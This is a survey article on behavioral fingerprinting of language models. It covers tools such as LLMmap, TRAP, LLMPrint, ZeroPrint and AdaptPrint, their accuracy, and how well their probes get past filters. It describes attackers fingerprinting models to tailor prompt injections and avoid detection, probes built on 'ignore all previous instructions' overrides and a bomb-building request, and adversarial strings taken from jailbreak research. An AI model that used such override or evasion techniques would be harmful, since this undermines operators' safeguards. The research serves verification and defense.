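# Behavioral fingerprinting of deployed language models by attackers and defenders

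## What is a behavioral fingerprint, and who wants one?

A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in a language model's outputs or timing that distinguishes it from other models. A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one using those probabilities. Models trained differently assign different probabilities, so their answers differ in ways that an outsider can measure. Companies build models into chatbots, search tools and programming assistants, often without saying which model they use, and outsiders use fingerprinting to try to identify it.

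Very short answers can be enough to fingerprint a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a color or a coin flip, in four languages, and allowed only a one-word reply. Random choices would have been spread evenly, but in the median test a single answer made up 71% of the replies, and the most common answer varied from model to model. When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves, the halves were about ten times closer to each other than the answers of two different models were. A single answer proves nothing, so the fingerprint is the full set of counts from up to thirty answers to each of forty questions, which together carry a good deal of information.

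### The operating-system analogy

The idea is old in network security. Nmap, a network scanner, has been able to guess a remote machine's operating system since 1998. The published standards for exchanging packets of data over the internet are ambiguous in places, so operating system makers have handled the unclear cases differently. Nmap sends up to 16 probes aimed at these ambiguities. One packet carries both the flag that opens a connection and the flag that closes one, and another is a ping with a nine in a field that should hold a zero. Nmap records dozens of details in the replies, such as the starting value of the counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross (most systems begin at 32, 60, 64, 128 or 255). According to Nmap's *OS Detection*, the program then compares the results with a database of more than 2,600 known fingerprints and, if none matches exactly, can print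 near-matches with a confidence percentage.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, carried the method over to language models, with a tool that recognizes the model behind an application from its answers to a few chosen questions. A probe, in this setting, is an input that someone sends in order to learn something from the response. They describe what the outsider faces in one line:

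o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

Here q is the question, v is the unknown model version, s is everything the operator has added around the model, and ~ means that the output o is drawn at random. The fingerprinter wants to identify v but sees only q and o.

The analogy with Nmap first fails because a model draws its tokens at random. The operating system determines much of what Nmap reads from a packet, whereas a model's answers to the same question vary by design. The operator controls this variation with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the probability of drawing that token at temperature T is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token; higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly across tokens. Lowering the temperature does not remove all the variation. Chauvin,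 Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the scores themselves vary between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the result.

A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of the user's message, can change a model's tone, the length of its answers, which subjects it will discuss, and even its name. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, gave several models the sort of system prompt a dishonest reseller might use, and every one of them claimed to be the model it was standing in for. Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable even without such a prompt. In Tian's tests, a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

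Many applications also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. The wording of an answer may then come from a product manual. Network scanning has a similar problem, since Nmap can end up fingerprinting a firewall in front of the target. Conversation history also affects answers, and that problem has less precedent. Tian reports that Google's Gemma-3-27B, when asked for a random digit, answered 3 in 94% of cases at the start of a conversation and 7 in 77% of cases deep into a long one. Any comparison with a stored fingerprint has to allow for conversation history.

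### Family, version and deployment configuration

Identifying a model can mean identifying its family or its specific version. A model family is a developer's group of related models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Models overview* divides Claude further into lines with names such as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A model version is one specific release, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, whose identifier, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, points to a single snapshot. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier, the numbers a model learned in training, stay fixed, and that an updated model gets a new identifier.

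A deployment configuration is the system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval and filters that an operator adds around a model. Anthropic adds its own system prompt to Claude on the Claude website, but not when a programmer reaches the same version through the API, the interface by which other software sends it requests. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks these prompts and lists two for Haiku 4.5, dated October 15, 2025 and January 18, 2026. Counting the API with no added prompt, that version has had at least three configurations. It has certainly had more, because according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, chats with web search turned on use other prompts, which Anthropic does not publish.

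Configuration can change a model's behavior considerably. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on the website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Smaller differences can appear even when an operator changes nothing, because Anthropic sometimes updates the request router, safety classifiers and sampling code without changing the model's weights. A fingerprinter who notices new behavior therefore cannot assume that the model version has changed.

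### Four different questions

People use the word "fingerprinting" for several jobs that need different evidence.

Identification means deciding which of many models is answering. It is closed-set if the model is assumed to be on a known list and open-set if it may not be. A closed-set method names a model on its list even when the real one is missing.

Verification means deciding whether the model answering is the one claimed. The usual worry is model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it named or sold. The verifier has only one model to check for and needs a reference, normally answers from a source known to run the genuine model. Bruckner measures the distance between the reference answers and the new ones, averages it over the questions, and accepts the claim if the average falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer honest providers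 but accepts more impostors. When the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3%. Identifying a model's family from the same data was much less accurate, with 59.5% correct against 18.4% for chance. This was harder because the test had to classify each model by its resemblance to related models, without reference answers from the model itself.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a service may fail verification against the reference because it runs another model, or because of an undisclosed retrieval component, a tool or some other change in the software around the right model. Their test uses only the answers, so it cannot distinguish these causes.

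Change detection tests whether a service still behaves as it did before. It requires only a record of the service's earlier behavior, not the model's name or an outside reference. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) define it as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same at two moments, though in practice they want to detect changes from any cause. They cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A customer who checked the model's identity during those weeks would have correctly confirmed that it was Claude Sonnet 4 but missed the problem.

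The remaining job is judging susceptibility, or which attacks would work. Knowing the model's name helps but doesn't settle the question. Nmap's *Chapter 8. Remote OS Detection* describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where distributors of operating systems often add security fixes to an old release without changing its version number, so a machine that looks vulnerable may be safe. An operator can likewise put a filter in front of a model with a known weakness. A deployed model is also sometimes more vulnerable than other people's tests of it suggest, because the operator has left out the protective instructions those tests relied on.

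### Probing, watching and planting

Active fingerprinting involves sending probes to a model, while passive fingerprinting relies on whatever the model writes anyway, such as an email or a chat log. In networking, passive fingerprinting is harder because the observer can't choose the traffic, according to Nmap's documentation. It is easier with language models because they produce so much text. Given full chat replies, Sun and colleagues, whose work Bruckner cites, picked the right model out of five 97% of the time.

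Active probes let the fingerprinter choose revealing questions and repeat them, but they can be recognizable as probes. Tian trained a simple text classifier that caught 98% of the probes from four common families while wrongly flagging 1% of real user requests. An operator with such a classifier could handle probes differently from real requests.

All the fingerprints described so far are natural, meaning that they arise from training without anyone intending them. A developer can also add a mark deliberately. A text watermark slightly shifts token probabilities so that the output carries a statistical pattern that a matching detector can find. A developer can also train a model before release to give a set reply to a secret trigger phrase, then later send that phrase to a suspicious service and check for the reply.

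Researchers use the word "fingerprint" inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for natural characteristics and calls planted signals watermarks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) also counts trigger phrases as fingerprints. Miao and colleagues call planted marks "active" and natural ones "passive", but those words were already used for probing and watching. The first usage is the clearest, and in that sense a behavioral fingerprint is always natural.

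Planted and natural fingerprints suit different people. A planted mark gives its owner something definite to look for, but someone who controls the model has to plant it in advance. Conclusions from natural resemblance are generally probabilistic, as Liu and colleagues note. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses two advantages of natural fingerprints: they need no extra training, and they work on models already in circulation. Natural fingerprints are the only option for customers and attackers, who have no say in how the developer trains the model.

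### The interested parties

Attackers want to know which model they are attacking. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) says operators hide their model to make upgrades easier, leave room for customization and reduce exposure to attacks that suit one particular model. Many such attacks are prompt injections, in which text in a model's input gets it to follow someone other than its operator or user. A typical example is a hidden instruction in a web page that the model summarizes. An attacker who knows the model's version can download a copy if the developer has published the weights, then use the copy's internal calculations to search for wording that works. Pasquini and colleagues observe that an attacker without the weights can rehearse against the developer's own API and approach the real target only at the end, which lowers the risk of detection. Other attackers start by scanning the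 internet for exposed model servers.

Paying customers want to know what they are buying, especially from resellers that offer famous models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. The sample is small, and the researchers caution that even a match with some other model supports but does not prove substitution. Still, academics who bought access from one of these resellers may have named the wrong model in their papers. Regulators have a related interest, since they assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the possibility that compliance documents describe a model that customers no longer receive.

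Model owners use fingerprints to check for copying and license breaches. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to a public repository, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Xu and colleagues also describe a case from that year in which the team behind Llama3-V withdrew the model after admitting that they had built it from someone else's without attribution. An owner may have access only to the suspect model's answers, and Shao and colleagues assume that the copier will have retrained the model slightly or given it a new system prompt.

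Investigators of fraud or disinformation often have only a finished text and no service to query. To identify the model that wrote the text, they depend on passive methods or on a watermark, if the developer included one.

Defenders of computer networks have a newer reason to care about behavioral fingerprints, because an intruder may now be a language model. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can browse, execute commands or send messages in pursuit of a goal. An AI-driven intruder is an agent that carries out an attack in place of a person or a fixed script. Defenders have long used bait against intruders. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspect, and a honeynet is a network of honeypots. A honeytoken is a fake credential or file that raises an alert when someone uses it. A canary is a unique marker, such as a random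 string in a document, whose reappearance elsewhere shows that someone or something read the text or passed it on. Defenders can now also plant a decoy instruction, a line of text that a language model might obey but a fixed script would ignore.

Organizations that run their own agents also have to watch them for hijacking, in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions, perhaps after reading a prompt injection in an email. A hijacked agent's model and credentials are genuine, so neither identification nor verification will catch it. The defender needs to learn whose instructions the agent is following. A decoy instruction can help here too, if a properly working agent would ignore it.

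## How do questions reveal which model is answering?

The simplest probe is to ask the model what it is. Network testers do something similar with servers, many of which announce their software's name and version in a greeting called a banner. A language model has no such record, so it generates its name like any other text, from patterns learned in training and from its input, and either can make the answer wrong.

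Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave a false answer when asked directly what model they were. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, Falcon-40B named OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Most of the models they tested could not name themselves correctly, and those that could usually gave only their model family. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Pasquini and colleagues think false names usually come from training on other models' output, most often OpenAI's, which teaches a model to introduce itself as those models do.

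A model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence that a company has relabeled someone else's model. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. They compared the outputs of these models with those of other models, found clear differences, and concluded that the false names were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. The differences are evidence against simple relabeling, but they don't rule out training on another model's answers, which could pass on the name without making the outputs match.

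Newer models still misidentify themselves. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) questioned 16 recent models about their identity indirectly, using stories, hypothetical situations and pictures, with up to three follow-up questions. GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never gave a false identity, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 82% of conversations. Rates also differed within a model family, from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain designed their prompts to cause these errors, so an ordinary question would probably produce fewer.

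Even a truthful answer may be too vague to identify a version. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. The models could identify their family but not their version, or whether they were, say, a Haiku or an Opus. In an ordinary chat window, the system prompt provides this information.

An operator can just as easily put a false name in the system prompt, as Tian's reseller prompts did. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, had already made GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo identify themselves as Anthropic's Claude. A system prompt saying the model was unfamiliar with OpenAI was enough to make both deny any connection with the company.

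A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently and the fingerprinter knows which models tend to give it. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi, so asking for a name distinguishes the two.

### Choosing the questions

LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, applies this idea to a whole set of questions. They set two criteria for a good one. First, different models should answer it differently. If d measures how far apart two answers are, the best question q* by this criterion is the one with the largest average distance over pairs of model versions v and v′:

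q* = argmax_q E_(v,v′) [ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q) ) ]

Second, one model should answer it in much the same way however the operator has set it up. Here the best question has the smallest average distance over pairs of configurations s and s′ of the same version:

q* = argmin_q E_(s,s′) [ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

A question can easily meet one criterion and fail the other. Every model will say that two and two make four, whatever its system prompt, so the answer is stable but doesn't help identify the model. A request for a poem gets different poems from different models, but also from the same model under different system prompts. Pasquini and colleagues used the formulas as a guide. Solving them directly would have meant optimizing the wording of a question across many models at once.

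Pasquini and colleagues found several kinds of question that did reasonably well on both counts. Models often invent answers to questions about their training, but the answers differ between versions. Harmful requests work because models refuse them in characteristic words, and the training behind a refusal usually outweighs the system prompt. Questions with an expected answer, such as whether climate change is real, also draw on that training and get longer replies. They also tried malformed inputs, much as Nmap sends malformed packets. For example, when a greeting mixes several languages, models differ in which one they use to reply.

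The system prompt can affect how a model answers some questions, particularly those about identity. For these, Pasquini and colleagues used a prompt injection technique, wrapping the question in stray brackets and an order to ignore all previous instructions. Adding this override to a question about who created the model raised accuracy by 4%. It helped little with harmful requests, because the answers to those were already stable.

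LLMmap's final eight questions, in order of how well each works alone, are:

| | Question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who created you? (with override) | Identity |
| 2 | How do you build a bomb? | Harmful request |
| 3 | What is the size of your training dataset? | Training details |
| 4 | True or false: climate change is a pressing global issue | Expected answer |
| 5 | What's your data cutoff date? | Training details |
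| 6 | What LLM are you exactly? (with override) | Identity |
| 7 | A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Malformed input |
| 8 | Is 9/11 real? (with override) | Expected answer |

Pasquini and colleagues used a greedy search to choose these eight questions from a pool of about 50, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. For each question in the pool, the search trains a classifier on the answers, then keeps the question that gives the highest accuracy. It then tries each remaining question alongside those it has kept, again keeps the best, and continues until it has eight. With a pool of exactly 50, this takes 372 rounds of training, whereas trying every possible set of eight would take more than 500 million. A greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best set, and Pasquini and colleagues don't claim that theirs did.

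### How two weak questions separate three models

The search judges a question by what it adds to the others, so it can pick one that does poorly alone. Suppose that an application runs model A, B or C, with equal probability, and that a fingerprinter knows how often each gives certain answers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that OpenAI created it | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Replies to a mixed-language greeting in French | 10% | 10% | 90% |

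With only the first question, the best strategy is to guess A if the reply doesn't mention OpenAI, and otherwise to pick B or C at random. This is right 90% of the time when the model is A and 45% of the time when it is B or C, an average of 60%. Asking it a second time leaves the average at 60%, and no number of repeats can raise it above 67%, because B and C answer this question identically.

The greeting alone also identifies the model correctly 60% of the time, since it separates C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from B. Together, the questions give each model a different typical pair of answers. A doesn't name OpenAI or reply in French, B names OpenAI but doesn't reply in French, and C does both. If the two answers are independent, the model gives its typical pair 81% of the time. The remaining combination, replying in French without naming OpenAI, is equally likely to come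 from A or C, and guessing between them at random raises the average accuracy to 84%.

A third question might separate A from the others without error. Alone it would score 67%, better than the greeting. Adding it to the question about OpenAI would still give only 67%, because neither question distinguishes B from C. A greedy search would pick the new question first and the greeting second, reaching 93%.

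### From answers to a model's name

Real answers are whole paragraphs that vary from one attempt to the next, so nobody can write a table like this by hand. LLMmap instead learns the patterns from examples. It first passes each question and answer through an embedding model, a ready-made network that turns a text into a list of numbers (1,024 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then joins the question's list to the answer's and compresses the result to 384 numbers. Including the question helps the system handle paraphrased questions.

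A small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, then combines the eight compressed lists into one, ignoring the order of the questions. The part that needs training has about 8 million parameters and takes up about 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

The closed-set version of LLMmap uses its last layer to score each of 42 known model versions, then picks the one with the highest score. It is trained on answers labeled with the model that produced them.

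The open-set version omits the last layer and uses the combined list of 384 numbers as the model's signature. It learns from pairs of answer sets. Training moves the two signatures closer together if both sets came from one model under different configurations, and farther apart if they came from different models. LLMmap stores known signatures in a database and matches a new one to the closest. To add a model, someone only has to ask it the eight questions, preferably under several configurations, and store the average signature. The network needs no retraining, so the database can grow as Nmap's has.

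### How well LLMmap worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on simulated applications rather than live services. They used 42 model versions, 36 of them downloadable and the rest from OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote or collected 60 system prompts and varied the temperature and a setting that discourages repetition. About a fifth of the configurations added retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step.

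The researchers used half of the system prompts and templates for training and the other half for testing. Otherwise, LLMmap might have scored well by recognizing the effects of a familiar system prompt. They trained LLMmap on each model's answers under 75 configurations.

The closed-set version was right 90% of the time with the first three questions and 95.3% with all eight, after which its accuracy levelled off. The hardest model to identify was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because LLMmap confused it with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which another company had made by training Meta's model further. To test whether the choice of questions mattered, Pasquini and colleagues ran the same greedy search on 30 everyday requests and on 30 questions that GPT-4o had proposed. Both sets worked fairly well, but less well than LLMmap's own questions.

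The open-set version averaged 91% accuracy on models it had seen in training. Its accuracy on models it had not trained on is a better guide to practical use, since new ones appear constantly. To measure this, Pasquini and colleagues left out each of the 42 models in turn, trained on the other 41, and then added the missing model's signature to the database. Accuracy fell to 81%. It was almost the same on ten newer models that had been used neither in training nor in choosing the questions. Whether LLMmap had trained on earlier models from the same families made little difference.

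Matching to the closest signature always produces a name, even if the database doesn't contain the right one. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to recognize unrecorded models from the pattern of distances to all the stored signatures. It was right 82% of the time on a test where half the cases were unrecorded models. In this open-set setting, LLMmap can mistake one known model for another or fail to recognize that a model is new.

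All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the next section looks at how the method has fared since.

Choosing questions more carefully can improve accuracy without asking more of them. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, replaced the greedy search with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different sets of questions and is rewarded for high accuracy with few questions. The three questions it selected from a pool of 50 identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three random questions. The task was easier than LLMmap's, with only nine small models and no changes of system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the learned questions beat LLMmap's first three. Much of the gain came from one model, SmolLM2, which the learned set identified 13 times out of 20 and the random set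 only 5.

### Writing a question for one particular model

LLMmap sends the same questions to every model. A model's owner usually wants to know only whether a service is running that model, so they can instead write a question that identifies only that model.

Gubri and colleagues started by asking models for a random number, which is a poor test by itself. Both versions of the Vicuna model they tried always answered 1234, so the answer didn't distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always answered 4529 with its usual system prompt, but gave other numbers with other prompts. Gubri and colleagues then changed the question, whereas Bruckner adds more questions.

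In the TRAP method, the tester picks a target number, such as 314, and adds a string of seemingly meaningless text to the request. A program adjusts this string one token at a time, over 1,500 steps, to make the reference model as likely as possible to answer with the target number. The procedure comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It requires the reference model's weights, because the program uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to try. Once the string is ready, the tester only needs to send the request to the suspect service as an ordinary message and read the reply.

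The string must not hint at the target number, or other models may answer with it too. One early string contained fragments of "forty seven" and the Roman numeral XIII, and a different model answered 4713. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 number-related words from the strings. For strings made for Llama-2-7B-chat, this cut the rate at which other models gave the target number from 3.8% to 0.13%.

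With four-digit targets, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the chosen number 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97% and Guanaco-7B 100%. Gubri and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.2% or less. Longer numbers are less likely to match by chance, but it is harder to make the model produce them. With five digits, Llama-2-7B-chat's success rate fell to 76.8%. TRAP could also distinguish a 7-billion-parameter model from the 13-billion-parameter version, even though both were trained on the same data. A single short reply can therefore be strong evidence as long as the service runs the unmodified model, but some system prompts made the test much less reliable.

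License disputes often involve modified models. An owner may suspect that a company has trained an open model further or quantized it (stored its weights less precisely to save memory). In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimized text to make a model and its descendants give the same wrong answers to simple questions, such as saying that the sun rises in the north. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for something subtler than a forced answer.

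Their tool, LLMPrint, uses about 300 prompts, each consisting of a request for a random word and an optimized string. For each prompt, the tool picks two tokens and adjusts the string until the original model slightly prefers one to the other as its first token. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's scores for the preferred and the other token, the program minimizes

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σₖ e^(zₖ) − z⁺)

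where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the sum covers every other token k in the vocabulary, and α and β set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term rewards the model for preferring the right token. The second penalizes a wide gap, because Hu and colleagues want a narrow preference that is peculiar to this model. The third keeps the rest of the vocabulary from crowding out the chosen pair, which would make the comparison unstable after further training.

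Any one preference could arise by chance in an unrelated model or disappear in a real descendant, so LLMPrint counts how many of the 300 preferences the suspect model shares. It reports a match if that fraction is far enough above the average for models known to be unrelated.

Like TRAP, LLMPrint needs the original model's weights. If the suspect service reveals token probabilities, one request per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the tester has to repeat each prompt about 100 times and count how often each first word appears, which takes about 30,000 requests in total. Preparing the prompts for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, but the owner has to do this only once.

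Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five original models and nearly 700 modified ones. From text alone, it identified between 87% and 96% of the further-trained descendants, depending on the original, and between 81% and 98% of the quantized ones. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The descendants it missed had often lost much of their ability. For example, the further-trained versions of Mistral-7B that it missed scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests.

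LLMPrint identified 94.4% of further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with no false matches. LLMmap identified 78.9% with 8.2% false matches, and TRAP identified 59.6% with 50% false matches. LLMmap's designers built it to name versions, and TRAP's designers built it to confirm an exact model, so this test used neither tool for its original purpose. Even so, Gubri and colleagues had measured less than 1% false positives for TRAP. The gap between that figure and 50% suggests that results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison, and that the figures inventors report for their own tools deserve some caution.

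### Measuring how the answers shift

Shao and colleagues' method, ZeroPrint, compares how much each model's answers change when someone slightly rewords a question. It does not need the weights of either model.

Shao and colleagues start with a simple building block of a neural network, Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, Y is the output, and W and K are learned numbers. The function f compresses its input, which hides some information about W. The rate at which Y changes with X is W·f′(WX + K), where W also appears outside the function. They prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, this rate of change carries more information about W than the output does. The proof covers only one such unit. They hypothesize that the advantage carries over to a full language model answering in text, and they test this by experiment.

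Nobody can nudge a sentence by a tiny amount as one can a number, so ZeroPrint replaces a few words with others of similar meaning. By default, it starts with two requests to complete a piece of computer code and makes four variations of each. It sends all ten texts to the model 20 times, for a total of 200 requests, and averages the repeats to smooth out random variation. An embedding model turns the texts into lists of numbers, from which ZeroPrint calculates how far each variation moved the input (Δx) and the output (Δy). It then looks for a grid of numbers J, called a Jacobian matrix, that links the two:

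Δy ≈ J Δx

The average of the two grids is the model's fingerprint. If two models' fingerprints correlate strongly enough, ZeroPrint classifies one model as derived from the other.

The estimate is rough because ZeroPrint has only four variations from which to work out each grid, and a grid has almost 590,000 entries when embeddings have 768 numbers. Many different grids would fit equally well, so the method adds a penalty that favors small entries. Using 14 variations per request instead of four improved the score on Shao and colleagues' main measure from 0.720 to 0.778.

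That measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a tool gives a higher similarity score to a randomly chosen related pair of models than to an unrelated pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. The benchmark contained 149 models derived from seven originals by further training, merging and other changes. ZeroPrint scored 0.720, well above LLMmap's 0.632, but its lead over TRAP, which scored 0.712, was smaller than the variation between runs.

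ZeroPrint's lead was clearer when Shao and colleagues allowed only 1% false matches, as an owner might before accusing someone of copying. It recognized 36.6% of related pairs, compared with 25.3% for LLMmap and 22.7% for TRAP. A method that reads the internal workings of both models recognized 63.4%. At that false-match rate, an owner who can see only a service's text would miss nearly two-thirds of the derived models in this benchmark, even with ZeroPrint, the best of the text-based tools tested.

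## How reliable is identification in real applications?

Pasquini and colleagues measured LLMmap's 95.3% accuracy on applications they had simulated, with fairly short system prompts and no filters between the question and the model. A company running a real shopping assistant may instead give it several paragraphs of instructions, block messages that look like attacks, and have it turn away questions about anything but shopping. Three of LLMmap's eight questions contain an order to ignore previous instructions and another asks how to build a bomb, so the assistant might never answer those four.

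### Questions that suit the service

AdaptPrint, which Li and colleagues released in August 2026, starts with a question that a customer might ask. A helper model writes the question to fit the service's subject, adding a few concrete details and a complication that rules out a stock answer. In one example, a shopper with little counter space has to choose between two expensive espresso machines for a couple who like different kinds of coffee. A good question produces much the same reasoning each time a model answers it, but leaves room for different models to word their answers differently.

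LLMmap and ZeroPrint compare models' answers to fixed questions. AdaptPrint also uses the service's answer to build further probes. A long hidden system prompt can strongly affect the answer to a short question, but it should have less effect on what a model writes after it has already produced several paragraphs. Li and colleagues tested part of this reasoning on four small models. They collected 50 answers from each model under varied sampling settings and calculated the probability that every model assigned to every answer. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers.

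AdaptPrint compares the service with each candidate model in three ways. Direct probing asks the service and the candidate the same question. Continuation probing cuts off the service's answer partway, presents it to the candidate as the candidate's own unfinished answer, and compares the candidate's continuation with the service's. It does this at three points in the middle half of the answer, chosen because the next word there is fairly predictable. Follow-up probing asks the service a second question about its answer, then gives the candidate the earlier exchange and the same second question.

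Each comparison of two texts x and y gets a similarity score that gives equal weight to meaning and wording:

A(x, y) = ½ cos(e(x), e(y)) + ½ |G(x) ∩ G(y)| / |G(x) ∪ G(y)|

e(x) is the list of numbers that an embedding model produces for x, and cos is close to 1 when two of these lists point in nearly the same direction. G(x) is the set of short word sequences in x, so the second fraction is the share of all sequences that appear in both texts. AdaptPrint discards the worst of the three continuation scores, adds the remaining four scores with equal weight, and selects the candidate with the highest total.

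Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 216 cases, pairing each of 12 models with each of 18 system prompts. AdaptPrint had 27 candidate models to choose from. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and in the top five in 92.1%. With one starting question, it was right between 56% and 66% of the time, depending on the question. Identifying a service cost about four cents on average.

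They ran three earlier methods on the same services, including Model Equality Testing (MET), a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. They also checked how many of each method's questions would get past three common filters:

| Method | Right model first, 27 candidates | Right model first, 12 candidates | Flagged as prompt injection | Flagged as jailbreak | Flagged as off topic |
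|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 54 |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 112 of 180 |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 133 of 144 |
| MET | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 399 of 450 |

The first accuracy column puts the older methods at a disadvantage because their reference library held answers collected under one general system prompt, whereas LLMmap's designers recommend averaging over many. For the second column, Li and colleagues built a richer library from the other system prompts. LLMmap's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 57.4%, though some of that gain must come from the shorter list of candidates. AdaptPrint's lead over ZeroPrint shrank from 32.5 percentage points to 8.8. With only one starting question, AdaptPrint scored between 72% and 79% on the shorter list, about the same as ZeroPrint.

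AdaptPrint's inventors ran this comparison, and one result suggests that the setup did not suit every rival method. MET scored 4.2%, below the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 models. Li and colleagues explain that MET often gave many models the same score.

The filter results are easier to trust because they follow from the questions themselves. One filter flagged half of LLMmap's questions as jailbreak attempts. The off-topic counts cover every question at every service, and more than nine in ten of LLMmap's questions failed that check. Harmless questions can fail too. ZeroPrint, for example, asks for code completions, which are off-topic for a pet-care assistant. Li and colleagues reported these counts separately from accuracy, so LLMmap would probably score below 57.4% on a service that used all three filters.

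Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on individual models, so anyone interested in one model needs the accuracy for that model. AdaptPrint did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 because MiMo writes unusually long answers and the wording score penalizes extra text. With a different wording score, AdaptPrint identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but its accuracy across all models fell to 32.4%.

The only live service in the study was a programming chatbot on the platform Poe, whose operator openly stated that it ran GPT-4o mini. AdaptPrint correctly identified the model from two messages. One success is weak evidence about live services in general, especially those that send different requests to different models. AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers both messages, and they have a fair chance of reaching the same one because they are on the same topic.

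### Family, version or derivative?

Comparing the two accuracy columns also helps separate errors about the developer from errors about the version. Each of the 12 hidden models came from a different developer. The 15 extra candidates in the first column were other models from five of those developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Adding them reduced AdaptPrint's correct identifications by only 14 out of 216 cases. With the shorter list, it made 28 errors, all of which named the wrong developer.

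LLMmap's errors followed a different pattern. Pasquini and colleagues tried it on newer models, including five from families already in its database. When LLMmap misidentified one of these five, it usually named another model from the same family or a derivative of one (an altered version, such as one trained further). Most of those mistakes would not have mattered to an attacker who needed only the family.

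Derivatives make it unclear what counts as a correct identification. In an appendix, Pasquini and colleagues took five derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how far each one's LLMmap signature, averaged over 25 configurations, had moved from the original's. The closest was an "abliterated" version, altered so that it would no longer refuse harmful requests. The farthest was UltraMedical, which had received extra training on medical data. It called itself an OpenAI product and, like the original, refused to explain how to build a bomb, but in different words. The other three had received extra training on software tool use, puzzle solving and general data.

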